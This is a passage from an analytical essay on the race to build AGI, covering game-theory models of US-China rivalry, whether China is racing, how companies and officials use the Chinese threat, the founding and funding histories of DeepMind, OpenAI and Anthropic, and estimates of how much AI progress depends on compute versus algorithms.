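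The model can't show whether governments or companies drive the race, because Abraham and colleagues assume that countries guide what their companies do. They also assume that both governments see the same risks and rewards, which is a strong assumption to make about the United States and China.

### Whether it is a prisoner's dilemma

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind and revise them in two stages. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

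| What a country gets if... | Supporters' view | After counting the dangers | After doubting the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| it races and its rival does not | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| its rival races and it does not | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The value assigned to a race between the two countries is lowered from 2 to 1 because a race would bring several largely independent dangers. Even if engineers learned to make AGI do what its owners want, a dictator could misuse it, or a rival could start a war to avoid being at the mercy of the AGI's owner. AI might also find nuclear submarines, which would make a first strike more tempting. A race would also leave less time for laws, treaties and public debate.

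Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because a lead might not bring domination. A country only slightly behind might still be able to defend itself. It could also sabotage the data centre that runs the leading model, or steal the model, since AI companies can't yet keep out a determined foreign intelligence service.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only in a strict sense. In the last column, a country whose rival holds back does equally well whether it races or not, and a country whose rival races does better by racing. A government with any doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore still race. Counting the dangers does not change the order of the payoffs, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still rank a mutual race above holding back alone.

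So Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case also depends on the claims that cooperation brings benefits of its own and that a country that holds back makes its rival more likely to hold back too. Suppose the benefits of cooperation raised the value of joint restraint from 3 to 4. A government should then hold back if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same. The two authors take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, a scenario they consider unrealistic.

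### Defeat, war and loss of control

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a country that races could lose to its rival, provoke a war, or lose control of an AI far more capable than people. Cold War governments faced the first two dangers but not the third, because missiles could not form plans of their own.

The danger of war comes partly from uncertainty. Governments can't count each other's AI the way they count missiles, and tests of what it can do are unreliable. Two governments might therefore both expect to win a war. Each might also fear that the other was about to gain a permanent lead. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either superpower would attack a nuclear-armed rival over research that looked harmless, but think this could change if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They add that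 a race would make a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to end in war.

Losing control of AI would harm both countries, so each has an interest in the other's AI being safe. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think governments could likewise share methods for keeping AI under control.

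Governments may race despite these good reasons not to. The nuclear powers accepted a risk of annihilation for decades. Rendall and colleagues themselves quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang's warning that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind.

### Whether China is racing

In 2017 the Chinese government announced that it wanted China to become a world leader in AI by 2030. American officials and defence companies took this as a challenge, but leading in AI can mean many things besides building AGI.

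Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China did not appear to be racing towards AGI. Most of the government's influential advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and thought current methods would probably not reach it. China's leaders had not made AGI a national goal, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. The leaders wanted to spread AI through the economy so that the country could rely less on cheap exports.

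China's official plans suggest that Beijing does not see AGI as a decisive weapon. The AI+ Initiative, the government's most detailed AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer points out. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, technologies that make a whole economy more productive. The government has also made no concerted effort to gather the country's compute in one place, and it probably would not leave scarce chips spread among competing companies if it thought AGI would be decisive.

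Some evidence supports the other side. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". This wording is cautious, but it goes further than AI+ did. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI.

Chinese AI developers' funding looks more commercial than military. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba can fund AI from its online shopping and cloud computing profits. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion from investors and a share offering, less than a sixth of what Microsoft has put into OpenAI. State-backed investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu bought stakes in Zhipu in 2025, but Chinese cities often invest in promising companies to attract business. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Transformer that Chinese developers are racing in efficiency, adoption and physical uses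 of AI, partly because Beijing wants this and partly because they have fewer chips.

China's low spending is hard to interpret because the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. With fewer chips to buy, Chinese labs could not have spent as much as American ones even if their government had told them to. Public plans might also omit a military programme, although a data centre as large as the biggest American ones would be difficult to hide.

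Much of the argument that China isn't racing also comes from one circle of researchers. The Transformer article is based largely on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, and Rendall and colleagues cite that paper and Ó hÉigeartaigh's other work. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three independent investigations would be. Still, the official plans are public, and it would be strange for a government to mobilise a whole country for a goal that it barely mentions. China probably had no crash programme for AGI in early 2026. It is much harder to predict whether it would start one if its leaders came to believe that AGI was close.

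### A false threat can start a real race

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a race with China for lasting dominance a "dangerous fiction", and says it is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The story is dangerous because Beijing may come to believe it and start racing. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, had warned that talk of a race could encourage people to neglect safety and make conflict more likely. But they also thought the talk reflected real changes in strategy, including China's ambitions. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke likewise accept that the US and China compete in AI, but they reject the more specific claim that China is sprinting towards AGI.

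Even if that claim is false, belief in it could still drive the American side of the race. In the late 1950s, American politicians and air force officers warned of a "missile gap", a large Soviet lead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs showed in 1961 that the Soviet Union had very few of them, but the United States went on to deploy a thousand Minuteman missiles anyway. So proof that China isn't racing would not show that rivalry between governments is unimportant, but would leave open why American officials believe in the threat.

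### What companies gain from the threat

AI companies have promoted the Chinese threat for years, often when they wanted something. In 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officers of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch", according to an account Transformer cites. In 2018, when Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to the Senate after a scandal over users' data, he warned that restricting facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones.

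Opponents of regulation later used the argument routinely. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 a group funded by Meta ran advertisements about the race, and its head argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China surge ahead.

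OpenAI's 2025 submission on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times and brings it into every proposal. OpenAI wanted faster approval for data centres, more government purchases of AI and looser copyright rules that would let it train on other people's books for free. Some of these might well help the United States compete, but officials have reason to be suspicious when a company uses the same threat to justify everything it already wanted.

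Companies also use rivalry with China to support opposite policies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants tighter limits on chip sales because China might overtake the United States with powerful AI. Nvidia says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each position suits the company that holds it, since Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and Nvidia wants to sell them chips, though both may be sincere. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then running the military contractor Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". He later co-wrote the warning about officials gambling with loss of control, and may have meant both the advertisement and the warning.

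### Officials with their own reasons

The best evidence that officials also hold the view independently is that the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, a policy that cost American companies money. It did so in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If companies had invented the threat purely for profit, they would hardly have wanted to lose access to one of their largest markets because of it.

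The officials behind the controls included Jason Matheny, who had studied risks to humanity's survival at Oxford, and Ben Buchanan, who came from a university research centre on security and technology. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how a general worry about the misuse of advanced AI became a worry about China. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviewed the academic and policy literature and found that government actors and policy commentators largely drive the idea of an AI cold war, because they see AI as vital to national security.

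These officials had some links to the industry. A national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had recommended tighter controls in 2021. Foundations also helped spread the view. Open Philanthropy, which gives money to reduce catastrophic risks, funded research groups that influenced the administration, and had earlier given OpenAI $30 million. But a foundation worried about catastrophe has little to gain from weaker safety rules, so a desire to avoid regulation can't explain its role.

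The Trump administration is harder to separate from business. David Sacks, one of its leading advisers on AI, is a technology investor, and another, Sriram Krishnan, was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Krishnan dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction", and Sacks defined winning the race as a world that runs on American technology instead of China's. The government wins by that definition when American companies sell more. The AI Now Institute calls this fusion of economic and security goals a critical asset for American AI firms.

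Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that the administration also let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chips to China in 2025, soon after publishing an AI plan with the slogan "Winning the Race", which angered national security experts. It later allowed sales of the more powerful H200 under certain conditions. Sacks argues that it is better for Chinese AI to depend on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. This may be sensible trade policy, but a government in an arms race like the one that prompted the Manhattan Project would be unlikely to supply its rival with a key material. Rendall and colleagues take the chip sales as a sign that the government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

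### Trump's answer to the labs

On September 12, 2026, Amodei said that the industry should slow down to let safety measures catch up, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. Trump rejected a slowdown the next day. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and said, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted that there might be some guardrails but named none, and that he blamed the warnings on unidentified "negative forces". He soon complained of a "sick conspiracy" against AI, according to *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (CNA, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted some safety measures but said that losing the American lead to China would threaten national security. China rejected the idea that AI governance was a contest,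 according to *AI’s Brake War* (Open Magazine, 2026).

Altman had warned officials about China when OpenAI wanted money and looser rules, but now the president was citing China to refuse what Altman wanted. The belief in a Chinese threat had evidently persisted after it stopped being useful to some of the people who spread it, which is difficult to explain if it was only a lobbying tool. Other companies still found it useful. In August, Zuckerberg had called for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

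The episode also tests the claim that governments would press on even if their companies wanted to slow down. Trump refused to slow the industry, but he did not order anyone to keep going. Sacks told the labs that they set the pace themselves and could simply agree not to build superintelligence. The administration left the decision to the companies, whereas a government running its own race would have had to replace them or compel them to continue.

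Each lab therefore remained free to slow down alone, but risked falling behind its competitors if it did. The leading American labs compete mainly with one another. If China stopped developing AI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still compete for the same customers, but the US government would lose its best excuse for not restraining them.

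## Whether belief or money came first at the leading labs

In May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI that would belong to the world through a nonprofit. He mentioned start-up-like pay for the researchers, but no product, customers or revenue.

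Some people think the founders' beliefs drive the race. In their account, a few people became convinced that AGI was coming and would decide humanity's future, at a time when it promised little profit. Anyone who only wanted to make money from AI in 2015 had an easier option, which was to buy shares in Google. The founders also distrusted whoever was ahead. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI because they didn't want Google to win, and Dario Amodei and others founded Anthropic because they had lost confidence in OpenAI's leaders. Musk started xAI in 2023, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Each founder meant to make the outcome safer but also added a competitor to the race.

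This view is compatible with the evidence from simultaneous invention. Other researchers would probably have built large language models without these founders, but they might have built them to improve search engines and translation. Several companies would not have made AGI their declared goal at the same time without people who believed in it.

### The convictions as an ideology

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, give a hostile version of this account. The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Some of their followers hope to improve human beings through technology, some expect machines to surpass us, and others give great weight to people who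 may live millions of years from now. Gebru and Torres trace the movements back to twentieth-century eugenics, partly through Julian Huxley, a biologist and eugenicist who popularised the word "transhumanism".

According to Gebru and Torres, these movements predict utopia if the right people build AGI and extinction if the wrong people do. Both predictions give believers a reason to build it first. Rich believers pay for the work, and talk of saving humanity draws attention away from the people AI already harms. Gebru and Torres also object on engineering grounds that nobody can properly test the safety of a system meant to do everything, because nobody can specify what it is for. They would prefer that researchers build tools for defined tasks.

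Money in the early years often came through these circles. DeepMind's founders approached Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through a conference on the technological singularity. Jaan Tallinn, a co-developer of Skype who worries about human extinction, invested in DeepMind and later led Anthropic's first funding round. In 2023 Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the rationalist movement, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", partly by helping DeepMind get funded.

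But Yudkowsky and many others in the same movements now want governments to ban the development of superintelligence. Since the ideology can lead people either to build AGI or to try to stop it, it can't by itself explain why some chose to build it. An idea's origins also don't determine whether it is true. Gebru and Torres make a better case that believers shaped the field than that their beliefs are mistaken.

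### DeepMind and its owner

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. In an interview published by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Jonathan Levin summed up their plan as "solve intelligence and then solve everything else". The company had nothing to sell. Legg already thought there was an even chance of human-level AI by 2028, which most computer scientists at the time would have considered eccentric.

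Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. Google promised the founders that it would not use their technology for weapons and would set up an ethics board, and they reportedly turned down a higher offer from Facebook. Their convictions help explain their choice of buyer and terms, but the need for capital better explains why they sold, since a start-up without revenue could not compete with Google and Facebook for researchers and computers. In a 2018 email, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy put DeepMind's running costs for 2016 at about $250 million, not counting compute. That was little more than 1% of that year's profit at its parent company, Alphabet.

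Hassabis hoped to avoid a race by gathering the best developers into one team, but the plan failed when OpenAI appeared. *Book review*, a review of the DeepMind history *The Infinity Machine*, recounts that Musk and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, heard about DeepMind's plans at its safety meeting at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and then angered Hassabis by backing OpenAI. Hassabis's plan required everybody to trust one team and its corporate owner, and the people most alarmed by AGI were the least likely to do that.

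DeepMind's managers then spent years trying to loosen Google's hold. They proposed a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those nonprofits use, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021 and left the review of DeepMind's work to an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives. Conviction explains why the managers sought more independence. Alphabet probably refused because it had paid DeepMind's bills for seven years and didn't want to give up control just as the research was becoming valuable.

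In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain. In August 2026 Hassabis stopped running the lab and became its chairman. In a memo to staff, quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), he described AGI as "close at hand" and said he wanted time for the big picture. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who told staff that "we have to accelerate all this work". Several engineers told Nolan (2026), in *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, that they feared DeepMind was losing its separation from Google. Google disputes this and says the lab keeps its research autonomy.

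Google can pay for AI out of its profits, so it doesn't depend on outside investors as OpenAI does. It still sped up its AI work because ChatGPT threatened its search business. Outside capital also affected DeepMind by drawing staff away. Engineers told Nolan that some colleagues had left to get shares in rivals that were about to go public.

### OpenAI outgrows its donors

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself that December as a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The original announcement, reproduced the same day in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), said AI should be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website says only "as possible".

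OpenAI's first employees gave up a lot of money to join. Co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in a February 2016 email that the founding team received $275,000 a year plus a small holding in Y Combinator's start-ups. Facebook had verbally offered one of them, Wojciech Zaremba, about $1.25 million a year. The lab was already racing DeepMind. Musk told his colleagues that they would either hire the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind", which he said was causing him "extreme mental stress". OpenAI had no shareholders or revenue at the time, so neither can explain the hurry.

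What changed was the leaders' estimate of how much AGI would cost.

| Date | What OpenAI's leaders expected to need |
|---|---|
| December 2015 | A "tiny fraction" of $1 billion in the next few years |
| July 2017 | Less than $10 billion of hardware to build AGI |
| March 2019 | Billions of dollars in the coming years |
| May 2025 | Hundreds of billions, perhaps eventually trillions, to train models and serve users |

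Sutskever explained the first increase to Musk in June 2017. A large cluster of computers had once given a lab only a small advantage, by letting it run many experiments at the same time. Engineers had since learned to combine hundreds of chips in a single experiment, so the cluster a lab needed to compete had grown by a factor of 10 to 100.

OpenAI could not raise enough money from donors. Its founding backers had pledged $1 billion, but the nonprofit received only about $130 million in donations. In January 2018 Brockman reported that he and Sutskever could persuade reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years. He wrote that those people had an "appetite for donations" and a "very large appetite for investments". Since the same people had heard the same argument, the difference probably came from the prospect of a return.

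The founders had been discussing a for-profit company since the summer of 2017. Musk demanded a majority of the shares and initial control. In a September email, Brockman and Sutskever told him they feared he could become an AGI dictator, the same danger they all saw in Hassabis. They also admitted that "the idea of financial return 2-3 years down the line" had been driving their own decisions. Musk broke off the talks, later proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, and left the board in February 2018. That December, according to OpenAI, he warned that the project needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

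In March 2019 OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would own anything above that. Investors had to sign an agreement that the mission came before their returns. Four months later Microsoft invested $1 billion. *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* (Vanian, 2019) called that sum "merely petty cash" next to what the lab would require.

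The need for capital explains well why OpenAI formed a company in 2019, but the founders' beliefs had created that need. In July 2017, Sutskever's list of what OpenAI had to do began with having "the best AI results each year". A lab that aimed only to study safety on smaller models could have run on donations for a long time. Belief and money don't explain the break with Musk very well, because all the founders expected AGI and agreed that it would take billions of dollars. They disagreed about who would be in charge.

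Their technical plans also turned out differently. In 2017 they expected to approach AGI by having programs compete with one another in games and simulations, much as DeepMind did. The product that made OpenAI rich came from language research, which hardly featured in those plans.

### The AGI clause

Microsoft's 2019 agreement with OpenAI let it use the lab's pre-AGI technology commercially, but gave it no right to AGI once OpenAI's board decided that the lab had achieved it. A company that cared only about money would have had little reason to write such a clause, because it kept the most valuable thing OpenAI might ever make from its biggest investor. Microsoft may also have agreed to the clause easily, since its lawyers had little reason in 2019 to expect AGI soon.

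The clause weakened as AGI came to seem closer. In 2023 Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly agreed to define AGI as a system capable of earning about $100 billion in profits. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel would have to confirm any declaration of AGI, and that Microsoft would keep rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 whether or not AGI was declared. In September 2026 Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era and noted that the term no longer triggered anything in the contract. Microsoft had good commercial reasons to want the clause weakened, because it could hardly build products on technology that a nonprofit's board might take away.

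### The board tries to use its power

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid". He was back within five days.

Testimony from the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI mostly suggests that the directors dismissed Altman because they thought he was dishonest, though many people had assumed they were trying to slow the race. Sutskever, who voted for the dismissal, had spent about a year gathering evidence that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", Reuters reported. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, complained that Altman said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). People who expect to build AGI may care more than most about whether their chief executive tells the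 truth, but directors of any company might dismiss an executive they believed was lying to them.

Capital does more to explain Altman's return. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. The crisis also endangered a planned sale of staff shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and of the four who voted to do so, only Sutskever had a financial stake in the company. But they could not keep him out, because OpenAI could have lost both its staff and its computers to Microsoft.

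Money alone doesn't explain why the staff supported Altman's return. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety, told the jury that she signed the letter demanding it because she expected Microsoft to care even less about safety. Sutskever also came to support his return and testified that he hadn't wanted OpenAI destroyed. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* quotes him on the lab's dependence on capital: "If there's no funding, there is no big computer."

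### The end of the profit cap

OpenAI (2025) announced in May that its commercial arm would become a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap on returns. Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when "there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not among many strong competitors. OpenAI also faced more direct pressure, because investors in its two latest funding rounds could reportedly demand $26.6 billion back if it did not restructure in time.

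The cap would have mattered only if OpenAI became extraordinarily valuable, which its founders said they expected. In 2019 they predicted "orders of magnitude more value" than they would owe to investors and staff, with the excess going to the nonprofit. After the restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit instead held shares worth about $130 billion, roughly a quarter of the company. That made it one of the richest charities in the world, but most of any future windfall will go to other shareholders.

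The nonprofit also kept legal control, which investors had little reason to want. OpenAI says it made this decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities there. The founders' convictions and the need for capital therefore don't fully explain the present structure, because officials with the power to block the deal also shaped it.

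### What Musk's lawsuit brought out

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit's mission. Each side told the court that the other had wanted money. Musk presented himself as the defender of the original safety mission. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI, control it, and even pass that control to his children, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

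The most awkward evidence came from Brockman's private journal. In 2017, while the founders were negotiating with Musk, he wrote "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" and worried that Musk's terms would ruin both "our ability to choose" and "the economics", according to Fortune (2026). Newsday (2026) reported that Brockman told the court his stake was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested none of his own money. According to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*, he also testified that his financial interests still came second to the mission, which prompted Musk's lawyer to ask why he had not given $29 billion of the stake to the nonprofit.

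OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) replies with longer extracts from the journal and from notes of the founders' calls. In September 2017 Musk himself had wanted to turn OpenAI into some kind of company while keeping it "essentially" philanthropic. Brockman's November notes show that he preferred a for-profit company but thought it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert the nonprofit without Musk. OpenAI chose these extracts to defend itself, but they still make it hard to separate the founders who were motivated by belief from those motivated by money. Within the same few months, Brockman seems to have wanted to build AGI safely, to be free of Musk and to become a billionaire.

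An October 2022 email quoted by Willison (2026) shows Altman thinking like any other competitor about how to keep rivals out. He proposed releasing a small open model that people could run at home, because this would discourage others from releasing similar ones and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Seven years earlier, OpenAI's founding announcement had promised to share research for everybody's benefit.

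The verdict on May 18, 2026, settled none of this, because the jury found only that Musk had sued too late. It deliberated for about two hours after a three-week trial. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*) or on whether Microsoft had helped it do so (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*).

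### Anthropic

Dario Amodei led much of the research behind GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left around the end of that year and founded Anthropic. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied the common story that they left because they objected to the Microsoft deal, pointing out that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself. He said that the group had its own view of how to develop AI carefully, and that arguing with somebody else's vision was unproductive. His account suggests that the split was more about trust than profit, but it doesn't explain why others who shared the group's worries stayed. Long friendships and a family tie may have contributed as much to the group's decision to leave.

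Anthropic's early investors largely shared its founders' beliefs. Tallinn led a round of $124 million in 2021, and Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire in the effective altruism movement who later went to prison for fraud, provided most of a $580 million round in 2022. That summer Anthropic had a working chatbot but did not release it, partly for fear of setting off a race. A company mainly after customers would have been foolish to wait. The race began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November.

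By spring 2023 Anthropic was telling potential investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Companies exaggerate when they raise money, but Amazon and Google went on to invest billions. In July 2025, when Anthropic was considering money from the Gulf states, Amodei told staff in a leaked memo that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He said he wasn't thrilled about it, but argued that staying at the frontier would be much harder without that money.

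Conviction explains why a trust elects most of Anthropic's board, since ordinary investors would prefer to elect it themselves. The company had already ordered so much compute by its November 2026 stock market listing that the need for capital explains that decision. Its status as a public benefit corporation is weaker evidence of motive. OpenAI described that form in 2025 as standard for AGI labs, including Musk's xAI, so it doesn't distinguish the more cautious labs from the others.

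### Whether capital keeps the believers in

The three histories suggest a combined hypothesis, that belief started the race and capital now prevents the participants from leaving. OpenAI was competing with DeepMind in 2016, when it had no shareholders. In 2023 its board removed its chief executive but failed to keep him out for a week. In July 2017 Brockman sketched a path from a nonprofit to a for-profit company in 2018 and then, at an unspecified date, to a government project. OpenAI reached the for-profit stage and stayed there. After the trial, the law professor Dorothy Lund told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that for-profit corporations were developing this important technology, not "some government-led initiative".

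A lab that raced despite facing little commercial pressure would be evidence against the hypothesis. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence comes close. It had raised $3 billion by 2025 without selling anything, and it says its business model protects its work from short-term commercial pressures, yet it is still trying to build superintelligence. Anthropic is also hard for the hypothesis to explain, because outside shareholders can't remove its founders. The founders say they keep going because of what less careful developers would do, which is the same reason Altman gave Musk in 2015. If they mean it, belief is still keeping them in the race, and capital may also make it harder to quit, which they don't want to do anyway.

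A lab whose leaders decided to stop would be a cleaner test, but no leading lab has tried. If investors, lenders and staff let the leaders stop, that would suggest capital constrains labs less than the hypothesis says. Individuals leave fairly often, but many of them start again somewhere else. Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab, and Jeff Dean left Google in August 2026 to start a public benefit corporation, in which Google will invest. Dean told the *New York Times* that the new company might make decisions against its purely financial interests. Capital pays for these people to open new labs more than it keeps them in place, so a quarrel between believers has far greater consequences than it did in the 1990s, when the loser would have gone back to a university.

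The hypothesis that belief came first fits the labs' founders better than the companies that followed them. Microsoft and Meta invested most heavily after ChatGPT had shown how many people would use such a product, and both had large businesses to protect. If everyone at OpenAI had lost faith in AGI in 2016, the race might have started years later. Google would still have a commercial reason to compete if that happened today, because it has a search business to protect.

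## How far AI progress depends on investment

Technical momentum explains the race better than capital does if AI would keep improving at nearly the same rate with far less money. If progress would slow sharply, whoever supplies the money sets the pace. Nobody can test this on a whole industry, but researchers have estimated how much of the improvement in models comes from more computing power and how much from better ideas, and some have calculated what would happen if spending grew more slowly.

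### Separating compute from ideas

A language model gets better when its developers use more compute, better algorithms or better data, and researchers are needed to find better algorithms and data. The effects of these inputs are hard to separate because the inputs have all grown together. The usual approach is to express each improvement as an equivalent increase in compute. If a new training method needs one unit of compute to match what an old method did with a hundred, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 100.

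*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) starts from an earlier estimate of this kind. In 2024, Anson Ho and others analysed hundreds of language models and concluded that algorithms had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The compute developers used grew roughly ten-million-fold. Because these gains multiply, they can be counted in factors of ten, which gives seven for compute and a little over four for algorithms. By that count, compute accounts for about 60% of the progress and algorithms for the rest.

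Some of the growth in compute came from better chips and would have happened even if spending had stayed flat. Moore's law, the old rule that chips double in power about every two years, gives a 32-fold improvement in a decade. That leaves a factor of about 300,000, most of which developers got by using more chips and running them for longer. AI chips have probably improved faster than Moore's law, but they would have had to become about 3,000 times better to explain even half of the seven factors of ten.

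### Algorithms that need large computers

The 40% attributed to ideas looks like the part that could continue without big investors. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small models and swapping out one modern component at a time. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, the changes, including the move to the transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, the type of network researchers mostly used for language before the transformer. Even with generous allowances for improvements they didn't test, the total stayed below 100, far below 22,000.

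Gundlach and colleagues then trained the older LSTM and the newer transformer at several sizes and found most of what was missing. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, they extended the trend to the amount of compute in use in 2023.

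| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale | Does the gain grow with compute? |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352 | Yes |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 | Yes |
| Other improvements | 2.6 | No |

Together these multiply to roughly 3,400. Counted in factors of ten, 88% of that comes from the two changes whose benefits grow with compute.

The transformer helps small models too, so less than 88% of algorithmic progress would vanish without big computers. Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain at a factor of about 20 for a model trained with around a millionth of the 2023 compute. Measured in factors of ten, that is a little over a third of the gain at full scale. A field that had stayed with such small computers would also have missed the millionfold growth in compute, so it would have made only about 14% of the combined progress. Even this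 assumes that its researchers would have spotted the transformer's promise, which is easy to overlook in small experiments because the transformer helps mainly at large scale.

The main weakness of the study by Gundlach and colleagues is that it draws conclusions about large models from experiments on small ones. The largest model they trained had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, whereas GPT-3 had 175 billion. They found that the two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of the gain if the difference in scaling between LSTMs and transformers were 25% larger or smaller. But few people have tried hard to make LSTMs work at large scale, so some of the transformer's lead may reflect years of tuning.

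The study also didn't test training data. Another team credited one newer dataset with a tenfold efficiency gain, though most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency. The study's coverage ends in 2023, before labs began making heavy use of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) to train models that reason at length.

### What a slowdown in spending would do

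*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses the link between compute and AI progress to forecast that progress. It measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, devised the measure and found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

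In their model, the horizon depends on *A* × *C*, where *C* is training compute and *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute. In the long run, *A* grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute, where λ is how strongly extra compute speeds up research and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If a lab's training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that rate, so if compute grows half as fast, the horizon does too.

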